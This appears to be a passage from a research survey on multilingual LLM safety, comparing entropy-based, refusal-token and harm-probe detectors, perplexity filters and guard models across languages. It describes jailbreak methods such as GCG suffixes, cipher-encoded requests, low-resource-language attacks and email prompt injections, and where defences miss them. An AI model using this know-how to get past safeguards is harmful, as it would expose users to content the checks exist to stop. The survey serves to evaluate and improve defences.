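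One set of toxicity items probably accounts for most of the Swahili result, since accuracy on it fell by 37 points. The models agreed with that set's labels only 57% of the time even in English, so some of the labels may be debatable. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the models missed abuse or flagged harmless text. Accuracy on the safety tasks fell by only 5 points in Tamil, but a language model translated the Tamil toxicity items, while people translated the Swahili ones, so the smaller drop is weak evidence that these models protect Tamil speakers better.

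## Whether uncertainty reveals unsafe answers to harmful requests

When a model answers a harmful request, its own probabilities might reveal the failure. A safeguard could then step in without a separate guard model. This would be most valuable in the languages where models refuse least reliably. Work from 2023 and 2024 found more unsafe answers in low-resource languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), reports that unsafe answers were about three times as common in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages.

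### Some models are least safe in English

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran the MultiJail requests on a much larger scale. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, each at up to four levels of output randomness, for 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language, giving 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged whether each response was safe. On a sample of 300, it agreed with one human evaluator 93% of the time and with another 97%.

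A plain failure rate mixes several causes, so Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing, where it separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- θ is the model's general ability to respond safely, and δ is how much that ability changes in a given language.
- β is the difficulty of the request in English.
- γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole.
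- τ is the extra difficulty of this particular request in this particular language.
- α is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ turns the result into a probability.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero. Suppose a model has an ability of 1, a request has a difficulty of −2, and α is 1. The chance of a safe response in English is σ(3), or 95%. If Swahili adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every request, the chance falls to 92%. If Swahili makes this particular request another 1 point harder, the chance falls to 82%.

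Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English: all 16 versions of Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Claude. Grok's answers were unsafe 22% of the time in English and 12% in Bengali. A failure to understand Bengali doesn't explain this difference, because only about 2% of Grok's responses showed any sign of incomprehension. OpenAI's models more often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

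The figure of 22 overstates the pattern because settings of the same model behave alike. With one setting per model, 6 of the 16 models did worst in English. DeepSeek's overall failure rate was also only about 3%, which leaves little room for differences between languages. But the pattern also appeared on a second set of requests, in 22 of 53 configurations.

Particular requests caused more trouble in low-resource languages. In Javanese, 44% of requests were harder than in English even after allowing for the language's overall difficulty, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17–27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps tended to involve theft and weapons. Bad translation caused a few of these gaps. In one case, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car", which is a harmless request. But overall, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

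### Ten tries at the same request

Zhang and colleagues also measured how consistently each configuration refused. If a share p of the ten responses to a request is safe, the entropy in bits is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If all ten responses are safe, the entropy is 0. It is 0.47 if nine are safe and 1 if five are. This entropy is calculated over two outcomes, safe and unsafe, rather than over tokens, so it doesn't depend directly on how many tokens a language needs.

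English had the lowest average entropy and the fewest borderline requests, while low-resource languages had higher entropy and more borderline requests. Whether a model will refuse therefore seems less certain in those languages.

However, this entropy would be useless as an alarm on its own, because it is 0 whether all ten responses are safe or all ten are unsafe. Entropy was higher in the safer configurations, with a correlation of 0.59 between entropy and θ. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safer models often operate near the boundary between refusing and answering, whereas Grok fails more consistently. A system must also judge whether each response is safe before it can calculate this entropy, and it could use those judgments to block the unsafe responses directly.

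Repeating requests is more useful for testing a model before release. If a model gives an unsafe answer one time in ten, one trial misses it 90% of the time, and ten trials miss it about 35% of the time. Testing each request once could therefore miss more failures in Javanese than in English.

### Refusals are predictable text

Token entropy seems to be a better warning sign. In *SAFETY INSTINCTS*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected responses to 1,000 attempts to get harmful answers from four models and calculated the mean entropy per token of each response. Harmful answers had higher entropy than safe ones in every model.

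| Model | Mean entropy, safe responses | Mean entropy, harmful responses | Best achievable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.16 | 57 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.67 | 1.16 | 30 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.91 | 1.41 | 53 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 1.02 | 48 points |

The last column gives the largest gap that any single threshold can achieve between the percentage of harmful responses flagged and the percentage of safe responses flagged. A gap of 30 points could mean flagging 70% of harmful responses and 40% of safe ones, which is a weak detector. The other three models do considerably better.

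Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which repeats a small set of refusal phrases until they become highly predictable. An attack that elicits a harmful answer moves the model away from those phrases and towards text it has been trained less to produce, and this conflict raises its entropy.

It is less clear that high entropy indicates harm. The comparison covers only responses to attempted attacks, and most of those responses are either stock refusals or harmful answers. An ordinary answer about cooking or travel isn't made of stock phrases either, so it may also have high entropy. Low entropy may be a good sign that a response is a refusal, but a safeguard has to distinguish harmful answers from ordinary ones.

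These results come from JailbreakBench, which is in English, and are broken down by model, not by language. A threshold based on them would probably not work for a language that the tokenizer splits into more tokens, because the same total uncertainty would be averaged over more tokens. With two and a half times as many tokens, the average for Llama 3.1 8B's harmful responses would fall from 1.16 nats to 0.46, slightly below its average for safe ones.

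Shen and colleagues also used entropy to train the models. The model wrote several responses to each prompt, and training rewarded those with the lowest entropy, without labels for which were safe. The rate at which Llama 3.1 8B resisted 20 kinds of attack rose from 84% to 99%. This works because the model's most confident response is usually a refusal. In a language where the model usually complies, the same reward could train it to comply more confidently.

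### Uncertainty while the model reads the request

A safeguard can also measure entropy in the request before the model answers, as a perplexity filter does. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) applied the output head to the middle layers of three models, calculated the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each point in the prompt, and checked whether entropy rose or fell as the prompt went on.

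The most successful score on two of the models was the share of steps in which entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts. Harmful prompts had more downward steps in Llama and Qwen3 and more upward steps in Gemma. If entropy went 5, 4, 4.5, 3, 2 in Llama or Qwen3, three of the four steps would be downward, for a score of 75%. Here is the AUROC of this score about two thirds of the way through each model.

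| Model | Harmful prompts against ordinary harmless ones | Harmful prompts against harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 35% |
| Qwen3 8B | 94% | 35% |
| Gemma 7B | 76% | 44% |

The score tended to rate the look-alikes, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in style, as more suspicious than the harmful prompts. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful. The choice of models supports this, because the Llama and Gemma versions were base models without the usual training to refuse. The researchers also didn't check whether any prompt produced a harmful answer.

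The harmful prompts came from three English benchmarks, and the results aren't broken down by language. Nikolenko and colleagues warn that tokenization and prompt length affect this kind of entropy. Splitting words into many tokens could badly distort the score. If uncertainty falls with each piece of a six-token word and jumps at the start of the next, it falls at five of every six steps. With Llama and Qwen3, harmless text in a language with many such words could therefore look like an attack.

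### The first token of a refusal

A third approach measures how close the model came to refusing. If a model has a 5% chance of opening with "Sorry" after one prompt and a 0.01% chance after another, it will probably answer both. But a refusal is 500 times as likely after the first, which suggests that something about the first prompt resembles what the model learned to refuse.

Hu, Piet and colleagues built a detector on this idea in *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024). For every token in the vocabulary, the detector takes the probability p that the response starts with that token and converts it to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It then adds up the log-odds using weights learned from labelled prompts. With Llama 2 7B and a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, it caught 43% of toxic ones. At the same false-alarm rate, the guard model LlamaGuard caught 5% and OpenAI's moderation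 service at the time caught 6%. The detector needs no second model and can act before the user sees any of the answer.

The refusal tokens that Hu and colleagues examined, such as "Sorry", "Cannot" and "I", are English, and they don't give results by language. To recognise refusals in other languages, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, made a separate list for each language and model. They sent harmful and harmless requests in each language and picked out the first tokens that were common only in responses to the harmful ones. Their score is the log-odds that the response opens with any token in the list R:

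refusal score = log P(R) − log(1 − P(R))

Some of the tokens for Qwen2.5 7B are only the beginning of a word, or of a phrase that can continue in other ways.

| Language | Refusal token | Refusal it can begin | What else it can begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 죄 | 죄송합니다 ("I'm sorry") | The word for "crime" or "sin" |
| Thai | ฉ | ฉัน ("I") | Other words that start with this letter |
| Russian | И | Извините ("Excuse me") | The word for "and" |
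| German | Es | Es tut mir leid ("I'm sorry") | Any sentence that starts with "It" |

Suppose a model gives 죄 a probability of 20%, and three quarters of the responses that begin with it go on to apologise. The chance of an apologetic refusal that begins this way is 15%, but a detector that uses only the first token would estimate it at 20%. To correct this, the detector would have to multiply the probability of 죄 by the probability that the next token continues the apology, which takes another step of computation.

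The problem is worse if the tokenizer splits a script into bytes. Ordinary Ethiopic characters all begin with the byte E1 in UTF-8, so an Amharic refusal and an Amharic answer could start with the same uninformative token. English can be ambiguous too, since the first token "I" can lead to "I can't help" or "I'd be happy to help".

A detector can learn some of these patterns from data, and it may not need much. With only ten labelled English prompts, the detector of Hu and colleagues caught 14% of toxic prompts at the same low false-alarm rate. But it worked better on models with stronger safety training, and they expect it to do poorly on weakly trained ones. This dependence on safety training is a serious obstacle in languages where a model rarely refuses. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 2% in English. A detector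 that measures how close the model is to refusing may therefore have little to measure in Yoruba.

Reasoning models add a further difficulty. Their output begins with their reasoning, so its first token isn't the start of a refusal.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can answer a harmful request as confidently as any other, but all these methods assume that its probabilities look unusual when it gives a harmful answer. If nothing pushes the model towards refusing, the conflict that Shen and colleagues describe doesn't arise, and there is no particular reason to expect its entropy to rise. The decision models in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* were likewise far more overconfident on Swahili safety items than on English ones.

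In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) asked whether models fail to recognise harm in low-resource languages or recognise it but don't act on it. They tested three models in 23 languages, grouped by the amount of web text available in each.

| Harmful requests refused | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
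| Qwen2.5 7B | 86% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 95% | 70% |
| Average | 88% | 44% |

The low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The models refused only about 10% of harmless requests in these languages, so they still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, though not well enough.

To look inside the models, Aziz and colleagues calculated a "harm direction" from ten high-resource languages:

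1. They recorded the list of numbers in one middle layer as the model finished reading each request.
2. They averaged these lists over the harmful requests and over the harmless ones.
3. They subtracted the harmless average from the harmful average and scaled the result to a length of 1, which gave the direction v.
4. They scored each new request by s = h · v, where h is the model's list of numbers for that request. A higher score means the request looks more harmful.

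This score also separated harmful requests from harmless ones in the low-resource languages, with an AUROC above 85% in most combinations of model and language. Yet some models with a high AUROC in a language refused less than a quarter of the harmful requests in that language, so the information about harm was present but often didn't lead to a refusal.

Harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages. Suppose harmful and harmless requests average 4 and 0 in English, but 2 and −2 in Khmer. The gap is the same, but a model that refuses above 3 would answer most harmful requests in Khmer. When Aziz and colleagues added the harm direction to the model's internal state, it refused more often, and low-resource languages needed a larger addition. This is evidence that the lower scores contribute to the failures to refuse.

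Wang and colleagues had reached a different conclusion with the same three models. They found that the direction linked to refusal was nearly parallel across languages, but that harmful and harmless requests were less clearly separated outside English, and they attributed the failures to this weaker separation. They measured it with the silhouette score, which compares how close each request is to its own group and to the other group. A higher score means clearer groups. Llama scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German.

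The silhouette scores don't explain the refusals well. Llama complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German, even though its groups were more distinct in Yoruba. The score also uses every dimension of the model's internal state, so two groups can score as overlapping and still be easy to separate along one direction. The account of Aziz and colleagues fits the evidence better, though they too found settings where separation was weak or where adding the harm direction didn't produce a refusal.

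*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reports a similar result from a closer study of one model, Sarvam-30B, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The study paired each of 100 harmful requests with a similar harmless one, which makes it harder for a score to separate the two by topic alone.

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In a middle layer, the harm directions in English and the Indian languages had an average cosine of 0.90. The change in the model's state that accompanied a refusal had a cosine with the harm direction of no more than about 0.10 in any layer, an angle of at least 84 degrees. It was also largest in the last layers, well after the harm signal appeared.

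Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised parts, called experts. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts most closely linked to harmful requests in each language. In a middle layer, English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language, but in the last layer it shared two at most. So the model seems to detect harm in much the same way in each language but use different experts to write the refusal, which could explain why refusal fails in one language and not another.

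The harm signal affects refusals even though it points in a different direction. When Kompella and Mahajan strengthened it at every step as the model wrote, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. They studied only this model in depth. They also checked a second model and found a similar gap in refusals between languages, but didn't test how refusal develops as that model writes.

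### Would a probe for harm work better?

These findings favour a harm probe on the middle layers over an entropy-based safeguard. The probe can give a harmful request a high harm score even when the model is about to answer it confidently. It also doesn't need a list of refusal words, and it uses a signal that languages largely share.

The probe still needs a threshold for each language, since harm scores are lower outside high-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two harmful and harmless examples in a language often improved the threshold, while answer-confidence thresholds needed about 200. For Gemma, a probe calibrated on one low-resource language worked almost as well on the others, with an average F1 score of 91% in both cases. For Llama, the score fell from 80% in the same language to 63% in the others, so a developer would have to check each model.

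They also used such a probe to control refusals, strengthening the harm direction when the probe classified a request as harmful and removing it otherwise. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, the refusal rate was 54.5 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. The difference was about 34 points without any intervention, and 33.6 and 6.8 points with two existing methods given the same examples.

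A probe for harm judges the request, so it can't tell whether the answer was unsafe. It would flag a harmful request even if the model properly refused it. It also requires access to the model's internal state, which developers who rely on commercial interfaces don't have. Aziz and colleagues mostly used ordinary instructions as their harmless requests, and the results of Nikolenko and colleagues show how badly a detector can do when harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. The original 14-language version of their dataset also came from Google Translate, and machine-translated questions can make a safeguard look better than it is.

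Entropy could still help where a probe is unsure, particularly if the developer sets the entropy threshold separately for each language. The case for using entropy alone is weak because high entropy has too many harmless causes and a confident harmful answer doesn't produce it.

### Defences in ten languages

Developers without access to a model's internal state can use defences that work on text. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) compares two of these defences on six models in ten languages, and neither uses token uncertainty. The first, self-verification, is a prompt that tells the model to check whether its own answer is safe. The table shows the share of unsafe answers to 200 plainly worded harmful requests, without and with this prompt, in English and the three low-resource languages.

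| Model | English | Swahili | Bengali | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% → 0% | 5.5% → 0.5% | 8% → 0% | 4% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6% → 0% | 6% → 0.5% | 1.5% → 0% | 2.5% → 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% → 6.5% | 33% → 17% | 38% → 29.5% | 49.5% → 34.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% → 11.5% | 45% → 30% | 54% → 59.5% | 50% → 34% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2% → 8% | 39.5% → 31% | 15.5% → 4% | 35.5% → 21.5% |
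| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% → 27.5% | 17% → 3% | 44.5% → 36% | 47.5% → 36% |

Self-verification nearly eliminated unsafe answers from the two commercial models in these languages. It was much less reliable on the open models and made the three smaller ones less safe in English. Atil and colleagues suggest that weaker models don't follow the extra instruction well. Languages with many unsafe answers before the change also tended to have many afterwards (a correlation of 0.88 across all the tests).

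The safety ranking of the languages also changed under two published attack methods. English was the safest language for plain requests but the least safe under one of the attacks, possibly because models understand complicated prompts better in English. Telugu, one of the least safe for plain requests, was the safest under both attacks. A developer who tested only plain requests could therefore put the strongest protection in the wrong languages.

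The second defence was a small classifier that reads the finished response and blocks it if it looks unsafe. Atil and colleagues trained it on Qwen2.5 7B's responses to plain requests, and its best F1 score on other responses from that model was 89%. It did about as well on responses to the two attacks, which were not in its training data. On other models' responses to plain requests, its best F1 score fell to 68%. It still caught 89% of the bad responses, but 45% of the responses it flagged were acceptable, and its accuracy varied by language.

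## False alarms on harmless text in other languages and specialist fields

Like Atil and colleagues' classifier, safeguards that check prompts can raise false alarms, often because a model assigns the wording a low probability. Someone who asks a harmless question about a rare medicine, or in a language that was rare in the model's training data, may then get no answer.

### How a perplexity filter works

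Researchers proposed perplexity filters as a defence against greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a 2023 attack. GCG searches for a string of about 20 tokens that makes a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. The string is usually gibberish with high perplexity.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two filters against this attack. The first blocks a prompt if its average surprisal per token (the logarithm of its perplexity) is above a threshold.

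The second is a windowed filter, which divides the prompt into chunks of 10 tokens and blocks the whole prompt if any chunk is above the threshold. Other versions slide the window along the text so that the chunks overlap.

Suppose a prompt has 60 ordinary tokens with a surprisal of 3 bits each, followed by 20 tokens of gibberish with 9 bits each. The average is 4.5 bits, so a filter with a threshold of 5 bits would let the whole prompt through, but a window over the gibberish would average 9 bits and trigger the filter. Using a window can also flag harmless text. If the prompt instead had 70 ordinary tokens and a 10-token chemical formula with 6 bits per token, it would average only 3.4 bits, but a window over the formula would average 6 bits and still trigger the filter.

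Jain and colleagues set each filter's threshold at the highest value found in a standard set of plainly worded harmful requests, so all of those requests passed. The filters stopped virtually every GCG attack. When the attacker also searched for low-perplexity strings, almost all of the attacks could pass the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one.

Averaged over five scoring models, the whole-prompt filter wrongly blocked 6.3% of ordinary English instructions and the windowed filter 8.9%. Rates for individual models ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%. Jain and colleagues considered blocking one in ten harmless requests untenable, and suggested sending suspicious prompts to another defence instead of discarding them.

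### Ordinary prompts with extreme perplexity

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 GCG attack prompts and nearly 175,000 ordinary prompts. Almost 90% of the attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts had values ten times as high as the attacks. Among ordinary prompts, high values occurred mainly in single words and short phrases, particularly those with non-English tokens, mathematics, code, misspelled English or odd symbols.

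Many of these harmless prompts were very short, whereas the attacks were long because they added a suffix to a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on two features, perplexity and the number of tokens. On F2, a measure that penalises missed attacks more heavily than false alarms, the classifier scored 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for the best perplexity threshold alone. It missed all 23 human-written attacks in the test because they read like normal prose.

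The length feature could work against speakers of languages that the tokenizer splits into many tokens. With GPT-4's tokenizer, a ten-word question takes about 12 tokens in English and about 119 in Amharic. A filter that lets an odd English question through because it is short could therefore flag an equally odd question in Amharic.

Fragmentation also tends to lower perplexity, as GPT-2's scores for Russian showed, so a filter based on GPT-2 might rarely block Russian. The prompts most at risk would be both long in tokens and hard to predict, which could include prompts that mix two languages or use informal spelling in an African language. Neither Jain and colleagues nor Alon and Kamfonas report false alarms by language, so their results don't show which effect is larger.

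### A filter that reacts to fragmentation itself

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes a filter that needs only a tokenizer, so it would work even with models that return no probabilities. The filter looks for harmful requests disguised with a cipher or another encoding. Tokenizers split such text into many short pieces. For example, GPT-4o's tokenizer turns 613 characters of an English speech into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. When a cipher shifts every letter three places, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

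The filter flags any prompt with too few characters per token, and the best threshold for GPT-4o was 2.92. On about 20,000 English prompts and 100,000 disguised versions of them, the filter was right more than 99% of the time with each of the four tokenizers tested.

The filter was much worse at telling disguised English from ordinary Chinese and Arabic. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore added GPT-2's tokenizer, which usually breaks a Chinese or Arabic character into fragments that mean nothing on their own. Each fragment decodes to at least one character, so the decoded fragments contain more characters than the original text. The Chinese for "how are you?" has three characters but takes six GPT-2 tokens. The filter can use the higher character count to recognize the script and avoid treating ordinary Chinese as a cipher. They didn't test disguised Chinese or Arabic, so exempting those scripts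 could let disguised attacks through.

The correction wouldn't do much for a language that mostly uses plain Latin letters but that the tokenizer splits into many small pieces. Mizo takes 1.81 times as many tokens as English, so a Mizo translation of the speech with the same number of characters would average about 2.6 characters per token, and the filter would flag it. This is only an estimate, because Zychlinski and Kainan don't report false-alarm rates by language.

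### What detectors of AI-written text get wrong

Detectors of AI-written text are the closest case in which researchers have compared false alarms between groups of writers. Many of these detectors flag text with *low* perplexity, because language models tend to write predictable text.

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of the TOEFL essays to AI, compared with 5% of the American ones. The 18 TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had lower perplexity than the others, probably because their writers used a smaller range of words.

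The two groups of essays differed in more than the writers' first language, but a second experiment changed only the wording. When ChatGPT made the TOEFL essays' vocabulary sound more native, their false-alarm rate fell to 12%, even though an AI had now edited them. When ChatGPT simplified the wording of the American essays, their rate rose to 57%. The samples were small and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, but *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review, reports a similar gap. Across six experiments, the median false-alarm rate was 55.7% for non-native students and 3.2% for native speakers.

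A filter that blocks high-perplexity text would be less likely to stop the essays that Liang and colleagues studied, but it could still stop a learner's hurried question if it contained grammatical mistakes. Limited vocabulary lowers perplexity and frequent mistakes raise it, so either can make a harmless writer look suspicious to some kind of safeguard.

### Eighteen languages and one tokenizer

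In *Luminol-AIDetect*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) tested such detectors on news articles in 18 languages. Fast-DetectGPT compares the probability of a text with that of similar alternatives. Binoculars compares how predictable the text is under two models. Their own method, Luminol, shuffles the sentences and measures the change in perplexity, which tends to be larger for machine-written text. The table shows how much machine-written text each detector missed.

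| Language | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | Luminol |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Spanish | 24.3% | 28.3% | 0.7% |
| German | 75.7% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| Chinese | 50.8% | 68.1% | 12.9% |
| Arabic | 100% | 88.7% | 0% |
| Hungarian | 100% | 68.3% | 21.3% |
| Slovenian | 100% | 81.3% | 51.3% |

The two older detectors failed in most languages by missing machine-written text. None of the three detectors wrongly flagged more than 2.3% of human writing in any language, whereas the TOEFL writers' essays were often wrongly flagged. A detector that works badly in a language therefore doesn't necessarily flag its speakers' own writing more often.

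La Cava and Tagarelli didn't compare token counts between languages or change the tokenizer while keeping everything else the same, so their experiment doesn't establish their claim that fragmentation caused the failures. Binoculars missed all the machine-written text in Hungarian and Slovenian, which use Latin letters, but only half of it in Chinese. Luminol missed nothing in Arabic, even though it uses the same model, and therefore the same tokenizer, as Fast-DetectGPT.

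Another of their tests suggests that training is the cause instead. They replaced GPT-Neo, the model that calculates Luminol's perplexities, with GPT-2, which has the same tokenizer but was trained on less varied text. Luminol's results got worse, especially in the multilingual test. The tokenizer can't explain this, but the change in training text may not be the only reason, because GPT-2 is also smaller.

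### When a guard model treats a script as a threat

Guard models can raise false alarms even when they don't use a perplexity threshold. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model from Astroware AI. Its developers at first translated only the harmful part of their training data, so nearly all the training text in non-Latin scripts was harmful, and the model learned to treat the script itself as a sign of danger. It rated the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

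The developers then changed the training data. For every kind of harmful request, they wrote a harmless one on the same topic with similar vocabulary, such as a question about defending against malware to match one about spreading it. They translated both into 46 languages, so neither the language nor the script indicated whether a request was harmful.

The next table shows how often the two released versions, with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, flagged harmless prompts. The last column gives the share of each group's training prompts that were harmful.

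| Language group | Harmless prompts flagged, 0.8B | Harmless prompts flagged, 4B | Harmful share of training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% | 45.4% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2% | 12.7% | 26.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% | 25.4% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 17.8% | 27.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 52.6% | 30.1% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 60.7% | 28.7% |

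In the table, the smaller model's rates for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic-script text are about the same as its 22.1% rate for English, which suggests that the new data removed most of the penalty for those scripts. *HaloGuard 1.0* concludes that every other group does much worse than English because it compares them with a 4.3% rate from a separate collection of English tests.

The two high figures, for Indic and Southeast Asian languages, may each describe a single language. The paper gives an overall average of 23.9% for the smaller model, and the rates in the table produce exactly that average if each group is weighted by its number of languages in PolyGuardPrompts, an outside test in 17 languages. Hindi is the only Indic language in that test, and Thai is the only Southeast Asian one. If the table comes from that test, the model wrongly flags about two thirds of harmless prompts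 in Hindi and Thai, and the results don't cover Bengali or Indonesian.

The paper attributes these two results to a lack of harmful examples in training. The last column contradicts this, because three other groups had even smaller shares of harmful examples and far fewer false alarms. A shortage of harmful examples would also be more likely to make a model miss harmful text than flag harmless text. The cause could be the underlying model, the tokenizer or the translations, but the developers didn't test these separately.

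The table has no row for the seven African languages in the training data. The developers also had trouble checking translations into those languages. They used a second model to check that translated harmful requests kept their meaning. In a trial, it rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that other checks had found accurate. The developers switched that check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

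### Code, links and dangerous-sounding words

Specialist text can trigger the same safeguards in any language. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a perplexity filter on emails that Google's Gemini reads for a user. Attackers can hide instructions in these emails, such as an instruction to forward private information. Against an attack that produces gibberish, a filter with a 20-token window caught 81% of malicious emails without flagging any harmless ones. Allowing a false-alarm rate of up to 1% raised the share caught to about 90%. The filter performed poorly against attacks written in readable prose.

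Even if a filter flags only 1% of harmless emails, most of its alarms can be false. If one email in 10,000 contained this attack, the filter would flag about 100 harmless emails for each malicious one it caught.

Shi and colleagues warn that no single perplexity threshold may suit every topic, because code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. They don't report how often the filter blocked harmless text of each kind. Alon and Kamfonas included 10,000 requests about Python code among their ordinary prompts but no collection of medical or legal text, so they don't show how a filter would treat a list of prescriptions or a contract.

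Guard models have a different problem with specialist subjects. A chemist who asks about chlorine gas uses familiar words, but those words may appear mostly in harmful requests in a guard model's training data. HaloGuard's matched pairs should help because they use the same vocabulary in harmful and harmless prompts. The developers also applied formats such as code blocks and encodings to both kinds of prompt, so that the format wouldn't indicate whether a prompt was harmful.

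Translation models tend to turn slang into polished prose, so HaloGuard's developers instructed theirs to keep the original tone. Otherwise, the guard model could have learned to associate a style with harm. Messages that mix two languages, such as Hindi and English, are still only partly covered.

### A drug name in several pieces

Perplexity measures how hard a text's tokens are for a model to predict. Suppose someone asks, "Can I take levothyroxine with coffee?", and the tokenizer splits the name of this thyroid medicine into "lev", "oth", "yrox" and "ine" (an invented split). The first piece is very hard to predict because the person could have named many other medicines. The remaining pieces are easy to predict if the name was common in the model's training data, but hard if it was rare or the person misspelled it.

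| Surprisal (bits) | Familiar name | Unfamiliar name or spelling |
|---|---|---|
| First piece | 10 | 10 |
| Second piece | 1 | 6 |
| Third piece | 0 | 5 |
| Fourth piece | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 25 |
| Mean per token | 2.75 | 6.25 |

A windowed filter with a threshold of 5 bits could stop a harmless list of unfamiliar medicines but pass an equally harmless list of familiar ones. A familiar name would have a surprisal of 11 bits if it were a single token, so splitting it into several tokens makes it less likely to trigger the filter.

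The probability a model assigns to the words of a question has little to do with whether it can answer correctly. It may explain correctly how coffee affects levothyroxine even if it gave the question a low probability, and it may answer another question wrongly even though every word was predictable.

The same confusion can arise when the model writes the name itself. Suppose someone asks which medicine doctors usually prescribe first for an underactive thyroid. The right answer is levothyroxine, also sold as Synthroid. Liothyronine is another thyroid medicine but not the usual first choice. Here are three ways the model could divide its probability over the first piece of the name.

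| Possible answers | Entropy at the first piece | Semantic entropy | Risk to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levothyroxine 50%, Synthroid 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits | None, as both names are right |
| Levothyroxine 50%, liothyronine 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | Even chance of a wrong answer |
| Liothyronine 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits | Certain to be wrong |

Token entropy is the same in the first two cases, because it measures uncertainty about the next piece of text. An error flag based on entropy would warn the patient about a correct answer in the first case but not about the wrong answer in the third.

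Semantic entropy separates the first two cases, but only if the program that groups the answers treats Synthroid and levothyroxine as the same medicine. In Hindi, it would also have to match a name in Latin letters with its Devanagari spelling.
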